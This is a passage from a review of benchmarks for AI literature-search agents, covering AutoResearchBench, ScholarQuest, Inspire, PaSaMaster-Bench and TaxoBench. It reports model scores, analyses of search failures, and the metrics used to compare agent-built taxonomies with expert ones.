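A reasoning mode, in which the model thinks at length before it acts, did not reliably help either. It raised DeepSeek-V3.2's identification accuracy from 4.21% to 5.67% but lowered that of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Max. All three models did worse at collection in this mode, with Qwen3-Max falling from 6.89% to 4.18%. The choice of search tool had a more consistent effect. Replacing the academic search tool with open web search lowered average identification accuracy over four models from 5.42% to 3.97% and average IoU from 7.9% to 5.1%.

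Repeated attempts raised the scores most. The *AutoResearchBench* project page gives the share of identification questions that a model answered correctly at least once in several runs. For Kimi-K2.5 it rose from 6.0% with one run to 24.2% with sixteen, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 7.8% to 21.2%. These are upper limits, because a user without the answer key wouldn't know which of the sixteen answers was correct. If Kimi-K2.5 had a 6% chance on every question and the runs were independent, sixteen attempts would succeed on 1 − 0.94¹⁶, or 63%, of the questions rather than 24.2%. Its successes must therefore be concentrated on a minority of questions that it can sometimes solve.

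The question filtering suggests the same kind of luck. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had both failed every question that passed the filter, yet they scored 6.96% and 2.75% in the final test. Unanswerable questions may explain part of these scores, but the models probably answered some questions correctly on a second attempt after failing them on the first.

### What went wrong in the failed searches

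Xiong, Luo and colleagues labelled a sample of wrong answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Seed-2.0-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. When identifying papers, Gemini and Seed most often chose a related paper that matched only the most obvious clues. Opus's most common error, about 40% of its total, was to rank another paper above the target when the target was already among its candidates.

At the collection stage, 85% of Opus's errors came from adding papers without checking all the conditions. Seed tended to apply conditions too literally and to stop early. Of Gemini's errors, 68% involved papers that were borderline matches for the query's meaning. Some of these errors may reflect vague wording as much as poor judgement.

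To check whether incomplete gold sets caused the low precision, human experts reviewed a sample of the papers that three leading models had returned but the gold sets did not contain. They found that 96% violated a condition, so incomplete gold sets explain little of the low precision.

### Papers that agents saw but did not open

In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (September 2026), Li and Zhao tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna on AutoResearchBench's 540 answerable identification questions. The agent could search for papers and search the full text of a chosen paper for evidence. It answered 24.6% of the questions when told to write short keyword queries, and 17.8% when told to use the whole question as its query every time.

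These scores are not directly comparable with the April figures. Li and Zhao's index held titles and abstracts for 3.16 million papers but full texts for only 7,703, and half of those were benchmark targets. That made the targets easier to find. Still, the experiment shows at what point each search failed:

| Outcome | Whole question as query | Keyword queries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 96 | 133 |
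| Wrong, after looking inside the target | 44 | 66 |
| Wrong, target in results but not opened | 67 | 277 |
| Wrong, target never in results | 333 | 64 |

Keyword queries brought the target into the results for 88% of the questions, up from 38%, but the agent did not open most of the newly found targets. Even when the target first appeared among the top five results, the agent later opened it only about half the time.

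In the keyword condition, the agent opened the target paper on 191 questions and answered 125 of them (65%) correctly, compared with 8 of the other 349. This difference doesn't prove that opening the paper caused the correct answers, since an agent is more likely to open a paper that already looks right.

Li and Zhao tested a harness that made the agent look inside at least one unread paper after each search before it could search again or answer. The agent made 27% more searches inside papers, but the number of questions on which it reached the target rose only from 191 to 199, and the number of correct answers stayed at 133. When the agent tried to skip the reading step, the harness chose the highest-ranked unread paper for it. These 1,720 forced calls reached the target on just 22 questions. The agent needed to pick better candidates, and reading more of the top-ranked papers did not help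 it do so.

The totals also don't show that, with the reading rule, the agent gained 60 correct answers and lost 60 others. Li and Zhao ran each condition only once, so many of these changes may be due to chance.

Keyword queries have an advantage even though AutoResearchBench's instructions tell the agent to write detailed queries and not to pile up keywords. Differences between the search tools probably explain this. Li and Zhao used BM25, and a long question with deliberately blurred wording contains many words that match the wrong papers. Some tools are even more sensitive to phrasing. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) describes a paper-search tool that returned nothing for a request phrased as a question but gave full results for the bare topic. An agent may therefore need to write its queries differently for different tools.

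### ScholarQuest's four kinds of query

ScholarQuest, by Pan and colleagues, contains only collection tasks. It first appeared in June 2026, and a later revision added newer models. Its corpus, ScholarBase, covers arXiv papers and the citation links between them. The queries, which Qwen3-Max wrote from a list of computer science topics, cover four kinds of intent. The table gives an example of each kind and the average share of the gold set returned by PaperScout, the best complete search system.

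| Intent | Example | PaperScout's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Papers that use deep reinforcement learning for video summarisation | 0.451 |
| Setting | Papers on privacy and security in healthcare | 0.366 |
| Comparison | Papers reporting that transfer learning outperforms random initialisation | 0.358 |
| Scope | Papers on software maintenance tools, excluding static analysis tools | 0.239 |

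To build the gold sets, Pan and colleagues rewrote each query ten ways and sent the versions to Google, arXiv and Semantic Scholar. They then followed citations to and from the most promising papers, up to two steps away, to catch papers that use different terminology. Several model judges read each candidate's title and abstract and gave it 0 for a mismatch, 1 for a partial match or 2 for a strict match. Only strict matches entered the gold set, and each of the benchmark's 1,111 queries has between 5 and 200 of them.

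Three human experts then graded 150 query-paper pairs from each score group. Of the 150 pairs scored as strict matches, they confirmed 129 (86%) and judged another 19 to be partial matches, so about one in seven gold papers fails some condition.

The number of correct papers that the judges rejected is harder to estimate. The experts found that 12 of the 150 papers with a score of 1 were strict matches, as was 1 of the 150 with a score of 0. Even the lower error rate can matter, because rejected papers can greatly outnumber accepted ones. If the judges gave 3,000 papers a 0 for a query with 40 gold papers, an error rate of 1 in 150 would leave out 20 correct papers.

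Across all 1,111 queries, Recall@All, which counts every paper a system returned, was 0.352 for PaperScout, 0.309 for PaSa and 0.290 for SPAR. A single embedding search with no agent reached 0.293, slightly higher than SPAR. The agents' advantage was larger in the first 100 papers, where PaperScout had a recall of 0.312, SPAR 0.269 and the embedding search 0.206. PaperScout and ScholarQuest share a first author, though PaSa and SPAR used the same corpus and tools as PaperScout in the test.

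For the query on video summarisation, PaperScout found all 11 gold papers, two of them by following citation links. Its first four searches found nine. The tenth cites one of those nine, and PaperScout found it by following that link. It found the eleventh, on "video storytelling", on its twentieth call, through the citation links of another paper. SPAR found eight of the gold papers and PaSa found seven.

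### Newer models in the shared harness

The revised version of ScholarQuest also compares language models directly on a set of 100 queries. Doctoral researchers clarified these queries, removed wrong papers from the gold sets and searched for missing ones until a full round of checks changed nothing. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had the highest Recall@All, at 0.648. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.415, Kimi-K2.5 0.395 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro 0.357.

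GPT-5.6-Sol's 0.648 and PaperScout's 0.352 come from different query sets, so the difference between them does not measure progress. The small model trained for PaperScout scored 0.291 on the curated set, in the same harness as GPT-5.6-Sol. This fairer comparison shows a larger gap.

Some of GPT-5.6-Sol's lead may come from the set-up, since it had its own prompt for keyword search. Pan and colleagues also left six failed runs out of its average. Counting these as zero, over all 100 runs, would lower its score to about 0.61, still far ahead of the others. The gap is smaller at the top of the list. Within the first 50 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol's recall was 0.334 and Gemini's was 0.296. The harness orders the list, so the smaller gap may reflect the shared ranker as much as the models.

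More tool calls helped only when they produced useful searches. GPT-5.6-Sol made about 64 calls per query and collected nearly 1,100 candidates. DeepSeek-v4-Pro made about 61 but collected only 463 candidates and recalled little more than half as many gold papers as GPT-5.6-Sol. Gemini made half as many calls as GPT-5.6-Sol and did better than DeepSeek. GPT-5.6-Sol's queries averaged three words and Gemini's five. Pan and colleagues suggest that trying many short queries helped GPT-5.6-Sol find more new papers per search.

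### Conditions that exclude something

Queries that limit the scope by excluding something were the hardest for GPT-5.6-Sol too. Its recall was 0.405 on these queries, compared with 0.817 on queries about a setting. Four of its six failed runs were on scope queries, so its true recall on them may be lower.

Pan and colleagues describe a query for work on remote replication but not local replication, for which PaSa, SPAR and PaperScout each found none of the eight gold papers. The agents treated the excluded phrase as something to look for. BM25 scores papers higher for containing "local replication", even if the query has "not" before the phrase. Embedding the whole query causes a similar problem, because the query is still partly about local replication. An agent that then follows the references of the papers it found may find more papers on the wrong topic.

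A better procedure is to search for remote replication alone, then check each candidate against the exclusion. The agent often has no other choice. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* notes that in the tool for AstaBench's paper-finding task, a minus sign before a term does not exclude it. The agent must therefore remember the exclusion through many rounds of search while keeping it out of the queries.

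Returning forbidden papers would not by itself lower recall, so agents with low recall missed papers they should have found. Poor queries are one cause, and narrow gold sets may be another. For the query on software maintenance tools other than static analysis, 11 of the 12 papers in the gold set are about repairing faulty code. Maintenance covers much more than repair, so an agent could return many suitable papers and still score close to zero. The curated set should have less of this problem, but the large gap between setting and scope queries remained there.

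### Checklists across 38 disciplines

AutoResearchBench and ScholarQuest cover only computer science, while PaSaMaster-Bench has 244 collection tasks from 38 disciplines. Du, Jin and colleagues introduced it in May 2026 in *Towards Recursive Self-Evolving Agentic Literature Retrieval*, together with their own search agent, PaSaMaster. One task is to find empirical studies of federated learning in medical imaging that appeared in one of three named journals between 2023 and October 2025. Federated learning lets several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data.

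Experts in each field turn the request into a checklist, with separate items for conditions such as topic, method, application, journal and date. They check every candidate paper against every item, and a paper that fails even one counts as wrong, however close its topic. The checklist shows why each paper was accepted or rejected, which a single relevance grade does not. It can't account for papers the experts never saw.

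Du and colleagues scored the first 20 papers from each system. PaSaMaster had the highest F1, at 23.0%, followed by Google Scholar Labs, an agent-based version of Google's academic search, at 18.9%. The best general language model with web tools was GLM-5, at 18.2%, while GPT-5.2 reached 16.7%. Ordinary Google Scholar scored 1.4%, perhaps partly because it handles long natural-language requests poorly.

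PaSaMaster may have had an advantage in this comparison. The experts chose the gold papers from candidates gathered with its own search engine, web search and other language models, so a correct paper that only a competitor could find was less likely to enter the gold set.

The test also checked whether the returned papers were real and correctly described, which matters when an agent writes its answer as free text. The general models gave false source details for between 5.7% (GPT-5.2) and 32.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) of their papers. Du and colleagues count a wrong title, author, date or link as a false detail, so many of these papers may be real but incorrectly cited. PaSaMaster and the search engines had no such errors because they return only records from a database. This guarantees that the papers exist, but the agent still has to check whether they meet the conditions.

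## Literature search for an unsolved problem, with no stated test of relevance

AutoResearchBench and similar tests specify the conditions a paper must meet to count as a correct answer. A researcher with an unsolved problem can't give an agent such conditions, because which papers will help depends on the solution, which nobody has yet.

The helpful papers may also use different vocabulary from the problem. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchBench*, give the example of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. The missing idea in earlier work on multi-layer logistic regression was the chain rule from calculus, which a search for logistic regression would be unlikely to turn up. A search can also return irrelevant papers that share its words. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HyBIRD*, point out that a search on model compression (making neural networks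 smaller) can return papers on sentence compression, while the useful papers may be about using a large network to train a small one.

An agent therefore has to guess what kind of solution might work and judge papers by that guess. *Inspire*, a benchmark from September 2026, describes this with a simple model. The agent gives each possible kind of solution z a probability q(z), and the expected usefulness of a paper d is

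u(d) = Σ q(z) × r(d, z),

where r(d, z) is the paper's relevance if z is the right approach. Suppose the agent gives 90% to one approach and 10% to another. A paper that is ideal for the unlikely approach (r = 1) and useless for the likely one has an expected usefulness of 0.1. A mediocre paper on the likely approach (r = 0.3) gets 0.27. The same probabilities also shape the agent's next query, so a wrong guess makes it less likely to find the better paper and more likely to drop it if it does turn up. Search results can correct the guess, but only if the agent looks widely enough to get them.

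### Turning a published paper back into an open problem

Each task in *Inspire* starts from a recent, influential computer science paper, called the target. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the target's title and abstract and writes a brief of about 180 words on the problem as it stood before the target appeared. The brief gives the motivation, the limits of earlier approaches and the properties a solution should have, but leaves out the target's name, mechanism and results. The agent can search only literature from more than three months before the target appeared, and submits up to ten papers in order of importance.

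The answer key consists of antecedents, earlier papers that the target cites and builds on. Three language models grade each reference, using the target's abstract and, where available, the passages that cite the reference. A paper at the core of the target's method has a gain of 7, one that supplies a component has 3, and background has 1. Papers that supply tools or data instead of ideas get 4, 2 or 0.5, and incidental references get 0. The 476 test targets have 3,574 antecedents, but only 179 of these have a gain of 7, so at least 297 targets have no antecedent that the models placed at the core of the method.

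A problem's description can hint at its solution, which makes the solution hard to remove completely. The benchmark's builders had a model without search tools try to guess each target from its brief, and they flagged briefs that led to a confident guess. In one development example, on reconstructing images from a special type of camera, the model could not name the target but inferred that the solution probably used Mamba, a neural network design for long sequences. The check tests only whether the model can identify the target, so a brief can pass and still reveal the type of solution, which tells an agent much of what to search for.

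### Gain exposed, gain selected and the final score

The builders log every paper that the agent's searches return, which lets them score each run at three points. For any set of papers A, let φ(A) be the nDCG@10 that the agent would get by submitting only the antecedents in A, in the best possible order. If E is the set of papers that the searches returned and S is the set that the agent submitted, then

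- exposed gain is the average of φ(E) over all targets,
- selected gain is the average of φ(S), and
- the final score is the average nDCG@10 of the lists in the order that the agent submitted them.

An agent can submit only papers that its searches returned, and no order is better than the best one, so

final nDCG@10 ≤ selected gain ≤ exposed gain ≤ 1.

The exposure loss is 1 minus exposed gain, the selection loss is exposed gain minus selected gain, and the ranking loss is selected gain minus the final score. The three losses add up to the difference between a perfect score of 1 and the final score.

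As an invented example, take the problem of letting a phone's speech recogniser learn new words without forgetting old ones. Suppose the later paper solved it by borrowing the rules that computers use to decide which data to keep in fast memory. The answer key has three papers:

- A paper on memory caches has a gain of 7. The agent searches only for work on speech and forgetting, so this paper never surfaces.
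- A paper on robots that rehearse old tasks has a gain of 3. The agent sees it in the results but drops it because it is about robots.
- A paper on protecting parts of a network from change also has a gain of 3. The agent submits it in fifth place, below four papers that aren't in the key.

A perfect list would have a sum of 7/1 + 3/1.585 + 3/2 = 10.39, and each score below is a fraction of that.

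| Stage | Calculation | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed: robots and network papers, best order | (3/1 + 3/1.585) ÷ 10.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Selected: network paper, moved to first place | (3/1) ÷ 10.39 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Final: network paper in fifth place | (3/2.585) ÷ 10.39 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Reordering the submitted list could raise the score from 0.11 to 0.29 at most. To score higher, the agent would have to keep the robot paper or find the one on caches.

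### How six models scored

Claude Opus 5 had the highest final score, at 0.284. It found at least one antecedent for 72.3% of the targets, but finding several was much harder. The columns for three and five antecedents cover only targets that have that many.

| Model | Recall@10 | At least one | At least three | At least five | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.5% | 72.3% | 32.1% | 6.7% | 21.1 |
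| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.5% | 60.3% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 17.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 12.2% | 55.9% | 13.4% | 1.1% | 26.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.0% | 52.1% | 10.4% | 1.1% | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8.2% | 40.3% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 20.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 7.1% | 35.7% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 21.0 |

The number of tool calls explains little of the difference between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash made the most and came fourth.

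The stage scores show where each model lost gain. The last two columns give the share of selected gain that remains after ranking and the share of exposed gain that remains in the final score.

| Model | Runs that surfaced no antecedent | Exposed gain | Selected gain | Final nDCG@10 | Final ÷ selected | Final ÷ exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 0.480 | 0.386 | 0.284 | 0.735 | 0.591 |
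| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.1% | 0.323 | 0.269 | 0.189 | 0.703 | 0.585 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 30.5% | 0.326 | 0.233 | 0.164 | 0.706 | 0.504 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.3% | 0.290 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.691 | 0.520 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 52.5% | 0.184 | 0.148 | 0.110 | 0.742 | 0.599 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 56.1% | 0.153 | 0.119 | 0.082 | 0.683 | 0.532 |

Every model lost the most at the search stage. Measuring losses by subtraction favours this result somewhat, because a paper that never surfaces can't count as a selection or ranking loss. Ratios avoid this problem, and search still has the lowest ratio for all six models. Claude Opus 5, for example, surfaced 48% of the available gain, kept 80% of that when choosing what to submit, and kept 74% of the submitted gain after ranking. On AutoResearchBench, by contrast, Li and Zhao found that keyword queries surfaced most of the targets but the agent then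 failed to open them.

Selection still separates some models. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol surfaced almost the same gain, but Sonnet kept more of it and finished ahead.

Exposed gain may be low because the agent guessed the wrong kind of solution, wrote poor queries for a good guess, or used a search tool that ranked the right papers too low. The logs don't show which of these happened, but they do show that the agents were still finding useful papers late in their runs. Halfway through, the models had surfaced between 64% and 74% of the gain they would eventually surface.

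### Training an agent with hindsight

The builders also tested whether a model can learn this kind of search. They gave GPT-5.5 the briefs for earlier targets and the titles and abstracts of the antecedents, and had it produce several searches for each brief. They replayed these searches through the ordinary search tool and kept the best run for each target if it scored well enough and submitted only papers the tool had returned. They then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to imitate these runs without the information about antecedents that GPT-5.5 had received.

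After training, the model's final score on the test targets rose from 0.082 to 0.166, level with GPT-5.6-Sol. The 95% interval for the increase was 0.055 to 0.115. Exposed gain rose from 0.153 to 0.251, and the share of runs that surfaced no antecedent fell from 56.1% to 29.4%. Selected gain rose from 0.119 to 0.219, so the model also became better at keeping what it found.

The result comes from a single training run and has two possible explanations. The model may have become better at finding ideas for open problems, or it may have learned which kinds of papers score well against this answer key. The key leaves out references more than four years older than the target and holds at most ten antecedents, a limit that at least half of the test targets reach. The judges' instructions also mark down famous papers, on the grounds that any keyword search would find them. The published instructions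 to the agent mention none of these rules, so an untrained model may get no credit for recommending a classic paper, even one the target relies on.

### Useful papers that score zero

A problem can have more than one solution. If another team had solved the speech problem by adding new parts to the network, it would have built on other papers. An agent that found all of those would score zero if none of them was in the key. The builders reply that they measure the recovery of antecedents from "one realized lineage", meaning the line of work that led to the solution in the target, and that they don't score usefulness beyond it. This definition is reasonable, but it means Claude Opus 5's recall of 21.5% isn't the share of all useful papers that it found. Comparing models is safer because they all face the same key, although the score still penalizes a model that tends to pursue other approaches.

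In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that answer keys built from citations omit many useful papers. They asked 184 researchers about 207 of the researchers' own recent computer science papers. The researchers checked a description of the question as it stood at the start of each project, then labelled earlier papers that had advanced the project or could have done so. For questions about a particular subfield, the finished paper did not cite 43.6% of the papers its author labelled as useful, compared with 4.5% for the project's central question.

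The 43.6% includes papers that the researchers had not come across during the project, so it reflects missed opportunities more than uncited influences. *RATIO* (2026) similarly reports that trained retrievers often returned useful papers other than the one labelled as correct.

A survey by Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026), in *MUSES*, measures omitted influences more directly by asking authors which works had shaped a published paper. For the 313 papers with complete reference lists, authors named 839 works, 89 of which (10.6%) were not in the lists. The survey offered each author a shortlist from the paper's bibliography, which probably steered the answers towards cited works, so the true share may be higher.

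### Agents on author-labelled questions

The labels collected by Kim and colleagues can also be used to test agents without relying on citations alone. The agents searched a corpus of 191,000 papers, limited to work that predated each project's paper. For central questions, an agent running GPT-4.1 placed 37% of the useful papers in its top 20. Its search tool, an embedding model, placed 38% there when given the question as a single query, so the agent's further searches added almost nothing.

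Kim and colleagues chose GPT-4.1, an old model, because its training data ended before any of the projects' papers appeared. Newer models do somewhat better. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the embedding search by 6 to 7 percentage points on central questions, and its lead was about the same on papers published after its training data ended. However, each group had only 23 projects, and no agent beat the embedding search on subfield questions in this comparison. Claude Fable 5.1 found 51% to 53% of the useful papers for central questions, but its training data may have included the finished papers.

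Individual runs show the same losses as in *Inspire*. On a question about chain-of-thought reasoning, an agent running o3 found two of the four useful papers in its first search but left both out of its final list. On a question about how agents can use past experience, GPT-4.1 shifted to general searches on transfer learning and retrieved none of the four useful papers. The embedding search had ranked three of them in its top 30, but the agent's tool returned only ten papers per search.

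The papers that the researchers rejected were at least as similar to the question as those they accepted, so similarity did not indicate usefulness. A simple method of guessing at solutions did not help either. When GPT-4.1 wrote abstracts for imaginary papers that might be useful and used them as queries, recall on a sample of central questions fell from 0.40 to 0.23.

Even people who know the project probably couldn't get a perfect score. In a small check on one paper, co-authors identified between 43% and 60% of the papers that the first author labelled as useful.

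### What other benchmarks reveal to the agent

*MIR* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) sets a task close to that of *Inspire*. The system gets a research problem and its motivation, but not the method, and has to find papers whose methods could inspire a solution. It ranks a fixed collection once, so the test doesn't involve an agent that revises its search. Yang and colleagues use the same data for HyBIRD, a ranking method whose best version placed 67.8% of the correct papers in the top five, up from 64.9% for the retriever it builds on. These scores are much higher than those in *Inspire*, probably in part because the collection is small (4,700 papers, according to Kim and colleagues).

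In ResearchBench, the model gets a research question and 75 candidate papers, two or three of which inspired the later work on that question. It first picks three papers from each of five groups of 15, then three of the 15 that remain. GPT-4o kept 83.4% of the real inspirations after the first round and 45.65% after the second, when a random choice would keep 4%. This supports the claim that language models are good at recognising an inspiration on a short list, which is narrower than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that they are good at retrieving inspirations. Many of the wrong candidates were also easy to reject. GPT-4o's final choices included about 10% of the wrong papers closest to the topic but less than 1% of those from elsewhere in the discipline or from other disciplines.

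The models' mistakes on ResearchBench suggest why open search is harder. In a sample of 100 failures, Liu and colleagues attributed 56% to judging papers by the overlap of titles or abstracts, and 23% to missing papers from other disciplines that used different terms. In an open search, an agent that relies on shared words may never retrieve such papers. *TCA-SIR* (2026) notes that matching words and searching within one field often miss the inspirations that matter.

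*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does not give the system a research problem. The system is told who will write a future paper and what they have published, and it ranks earlier papers by how likely they are to be among the future paper's most influential references. The best nDCG over the first 1,000 positions was 0.15. Because the task is to forecast what a team will use, a system can do well by learning the team's habits without finding a solution to a problem.

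Pandey and colleagues give the system only one researcher's past papers. In 30% to 37% of cases, the top 100 results from the main methods based on this history included at least one work that the researcher had never cited before. Adding the title of the researcher's next paper raised one retriever's success rate by about 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on how the correct works were defined, and adding the abstract raised it by another 10 to 12 points. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect with an agent running Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its recall on central questions was 0.39 with the question alone, 0.50 with the finished paper's title and abstract, and 0.74 with its bibliography.

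## Organising papers into categories and combining them in reports

An agent that has collected useful papers still has to sort them and write up their combined findings. Survey authors often sort papers with a taxonomy, a tree of categories in which each paper belongs to one of the lowest branches. ResearchArena's mind-maps contain only the headings of such trees, so evaluators can't use them to check whether an agent put a paper in the right category.

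*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang et al., 2026) records the headings, and the papers under each, for 72 highly cited surveys about language models. Annotators with doctorates in computer science copied out each survey's taxonomy figure and assigned the cited papers to its categories. The benchmark contains 3,815 papers, about 53 per survey. It first appeared in January 2026, and a later revision added newer models.

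### Testing search and organisation separately

TaxoBench has two modes. In Deep Research mode, an agent gets a topic, searches the web and returns a tree with papers in it. In Bottom-Up mode, a model gets the titles and abstracts of the papers that the experts cited and only has to build the tree.

In the main test of search, from late 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research product, which ran on o3, had the best recall of seven products, finding 20.92% of the papers that the experts cited. Its average over three runs was 17.76%, so 20.92% is at the high end of its range. It listed only about 35 papers per survey, so its recall could not have exceeded about two thirds even if the experts had cited every paper it listed. Some of its rivals were at a disadvantage because the instructions for DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao excluded papers with no arXiv version, and a template error in Gemini's instructions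 gave language-model alignment as the topic of every survey.

Zhang and colleagues later tested three newer agents. They gave the agents a neutral description of each topic, because an agent given a survey's exact title can find the survey itself.

| Agent | Recall | Precision | F1 | Papers listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 20.92% | 29.29% | 24.41% | 35.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 25.14% | 8.00% | 12.14% | 171.0 |
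| GPT-5.6-Sol | 23.75% | 13.73% | 17.40% | 94.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 20.89% | 18.71% | 19.74% | 66.2 |

The highest recall rose only to 25.14%, and Qwen3.8-Max needed almost five times as many papers to get there.

When so many papers are missing, it is hard to tell how well an agent sorts the ones it has. If the score covers all the experts' papers, every agent's agreement with the expert's grouping is below 5%, mostly because of the search. Scoring only the papers that an agent found favours agents that found few, because a small set is easier to sort. On that score, Doubao comes first with 58%, ahead of o3 with 40%, but Doubao found an average of 1.7 expert papers per survey, compared with 11.1 for o3. Bottom-Up mode removes the effect of search by giving every model the same complete set of papers.

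### Four ways to compare two trees

Suppose a survey on malaria has eight papers, two in each of four groups. The table shows the expert's tree and two trees that an agent might build.

| Heading | Expert's tree | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Vaccines, Bed nets | Vaccines, Drugs | (no such heading) |
| Treatment | Drugs, Hospital care | Bed nets, Hospital care | (no such heading) |
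| Directly under the root | Prevention, Treatment | Prevention, Treatment | All four groups |

All three trees put the same papers together, but tree A has bed nets under treatment and tree B has no middle level.

The Adjusted Rand Index (ARI) looks only at the groups. It counts the pairs of papers that share a group in both trees and corrects for chance:

ARI = (observed − expected) ÷ (maximum − expected),

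where "expected" is the average count for random groups of the same sizes. Trees A and B both get a perfect 1. If an agent merged the vaccine and bed-net papers into one group of four, the observed count would be 4, the expected count 1.14 and the maximum 6, for an ARI of 0.59. Random grouping gives an average of 0.

V-Measure also ignores the nesting, so trees A and B again get 1. It is the harmonic mean of homogeneity and completeness. Homogeneity is high when each of the agent's groups contains papers from only one expert category, and completeness is high when each expert category stays together in one of the agent's groups. Unlike ARI, V-Measure has no correction for chance. An agent that gave each of the eight papers its own group would have a homogeneity of 1, a completeness of 0.67 and a V-Measure of 0.80, but an ARI of 0.

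Unordered tree edit distance compares the headings and their nesting but ignores the order of headings at the same level. Adding or deleting a heading adds 1 to the distance, and renaming one adds 1 minus the similarity of the two names' embeddings. If different names in the example count as unrelated, tree A has a distance of 2, because two of its lower headings have to be renamed. Zhang and colleagues divide the distance by the total number of headings in both trees, which gives 2/14, or 0.14.

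Sem-Path follows the headings from the root down to each paper. It lines up the expert's path with the agent's, adds the differences between the matched names, and adds 1 for each level that only one path has. A paper with a total cost of J scores

1 ÷ (1 + J),

and Sem-Path is the average over all papers. In tree A, the four papers on vaccines and hospital care score 1. The other four have one wrong heading in their path and score 1/2, so Sem-Path is 0.75.

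| Measure | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | 1 | 1 |
| V-Measure | 1 | 1 |
| Normalised edit distance (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Sem-Path | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Tree B, which only lacks detail, does worse on both structural measures than tree A, which has an obvious mistake. Every path in tree B is one level short, so every paper scores 1/2. The edit distance penalises tree B even more. An unrestricted version could turn the expert's tree into tree B with two deletions. Zhang and colleagues' version matches the trees level by level to keep the calculation fast, so it can't delete "Prevention" and move the groups below it up, and the distance is 8. Both measures therefore penalise shallow trees heavily, which matters because the models build shallow trees.

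### Shallow trees and forced depth

The experts' trees have an average of 4.86 levels, counting the root but not the papers. Zhang and colleagues ran 70 Bottom-Up tests across two generations of models, with different inputs and amounts of reasoning, and the models' trees averaged between 2.99 and 3.97 levels in every test. The table shows four of the current models at their lowest reasoning setting.

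| Source of the trees | ARI with the expert | Levels | Lowest-level categories | Categories with one paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.9% | 3.43 | 15.9 | 21.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 33.2% | 3.06 | 16.2 | 16.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.7% | 2.99 | 11.0 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22.0% | 3.56 | 28.3 | 43.5% |
| Experts | n/a | 4.86 | 14.0 | 17.0% |

GPT-5.6-Sol made twice as many categories as the experts, and almost half of its categories held a single paper. Small categories are rarely mixed, so its homogeneity was the highest of all the models, at 86.8%, but its ARI was the lowest. At the highest reasoning setting, ARI rose for three of eight models and fell for five. Longer descriptions of the papers often lowered ARI because the models made more and narrower categories.

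The trees may be shallow partly because the prompt contained an example with three levels. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four older models. A five-level example made the trees 0.17 to 0.76 levels deeper. An explicit request for about five levels worked better for three of the four models, and with that request GPT-5 matched the experts' 4.86 levels.

The deeper trees agreed less with the experts' trees. GPT-5 went from 19.5 to 35.1 categories per survey, and two thirds of them held a single paper. Its ARI fell from 29.0% to 14.7%. It had reached the requested depth by splitting small groups into smaller ones, whereas experts usually add levels by gathering related groups under a shared heading.

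### Calibrating Sem-Path

On Sem-Path, all 16 current configurations scored between 28.1% and 30.0%. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored some trees that they knew to be bad. A tree that puts every paper in one category scored 27.49%, only slightly below the models, and a random rearrangement of the expert's headings scored 28.11%.

Despite the low scores, the models did organise the papers to some extent. Their ARI was well above the 0 expected by chance, and the best ARI rose by 3.68 points from one generation of models to the next, while the best Sem-Path rose by only 0.87. The penalty for missing levels narrows the range of possible scores, since a paper whose path is two levels short can score at most 1/3, even if every heading on it is perfect.

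To remove this penalty, Zhang and colleagues collapsed each expert tree to the depth of the model's tree before comparing them. The models' scores rose to between 32% and 42%, a wide enough range to tell some of them apart.

Two graduate students also sorted the papers from ten of the surveys, without seeing the experts' trees. After depth matching, their ARI averaged 54.09%, compared with 40.81% for Kimi-K3, the best model on those surveys. The students scored higher on all ten surveys, with an average lead of 13.27 points (95% interval 10.69 to 16.06).

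This lead probably reflects the names of categories more than the placement of papers. When Zhang and colleagues kept an expert's collapsed tree but shuffled the papers among its categories at random, the tree still scored 77.29%, far above any model or student. Someone who guesses the expert's headings can therefore score well even with many papers in the wrong categories.

One published example also raises a doubt about the human baseline. The human tree groups the papers exactly as the expert's does, and where the expert has "Tool Creation", "Tool Employment" and "Tool Planning", it has "Tool Development", "Tool Utilization" and "Tool Strategy". The students were told not to look up the surveys and to report any whose structure they remembered, but such a close match is surprising for someone working from titles and abstracts. Some memory of the published survey may have helped.

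### What agreement with one expert can show

On ARI, the human advantage disappears. The table compares groupings of the same ten sets of papers.

| Comparison | ARI | Depth-matched Sem-Path |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 22.92% | 50.81% |
| Students with the expert | 46.27% | 54.09% |
| Models with the expert | 35.76% | 38.71% |
| Models with each other | 46.04% | 49.95% |

The models agreed with the expert more than the two students agreed with each other. One student had an ARI of 69.55% with the expert and the other 23.00%, a large difference that their average hides. If two capable people can sort the same papers this differently, a model's ARI of 36% is no evidence that it sorts them badly.

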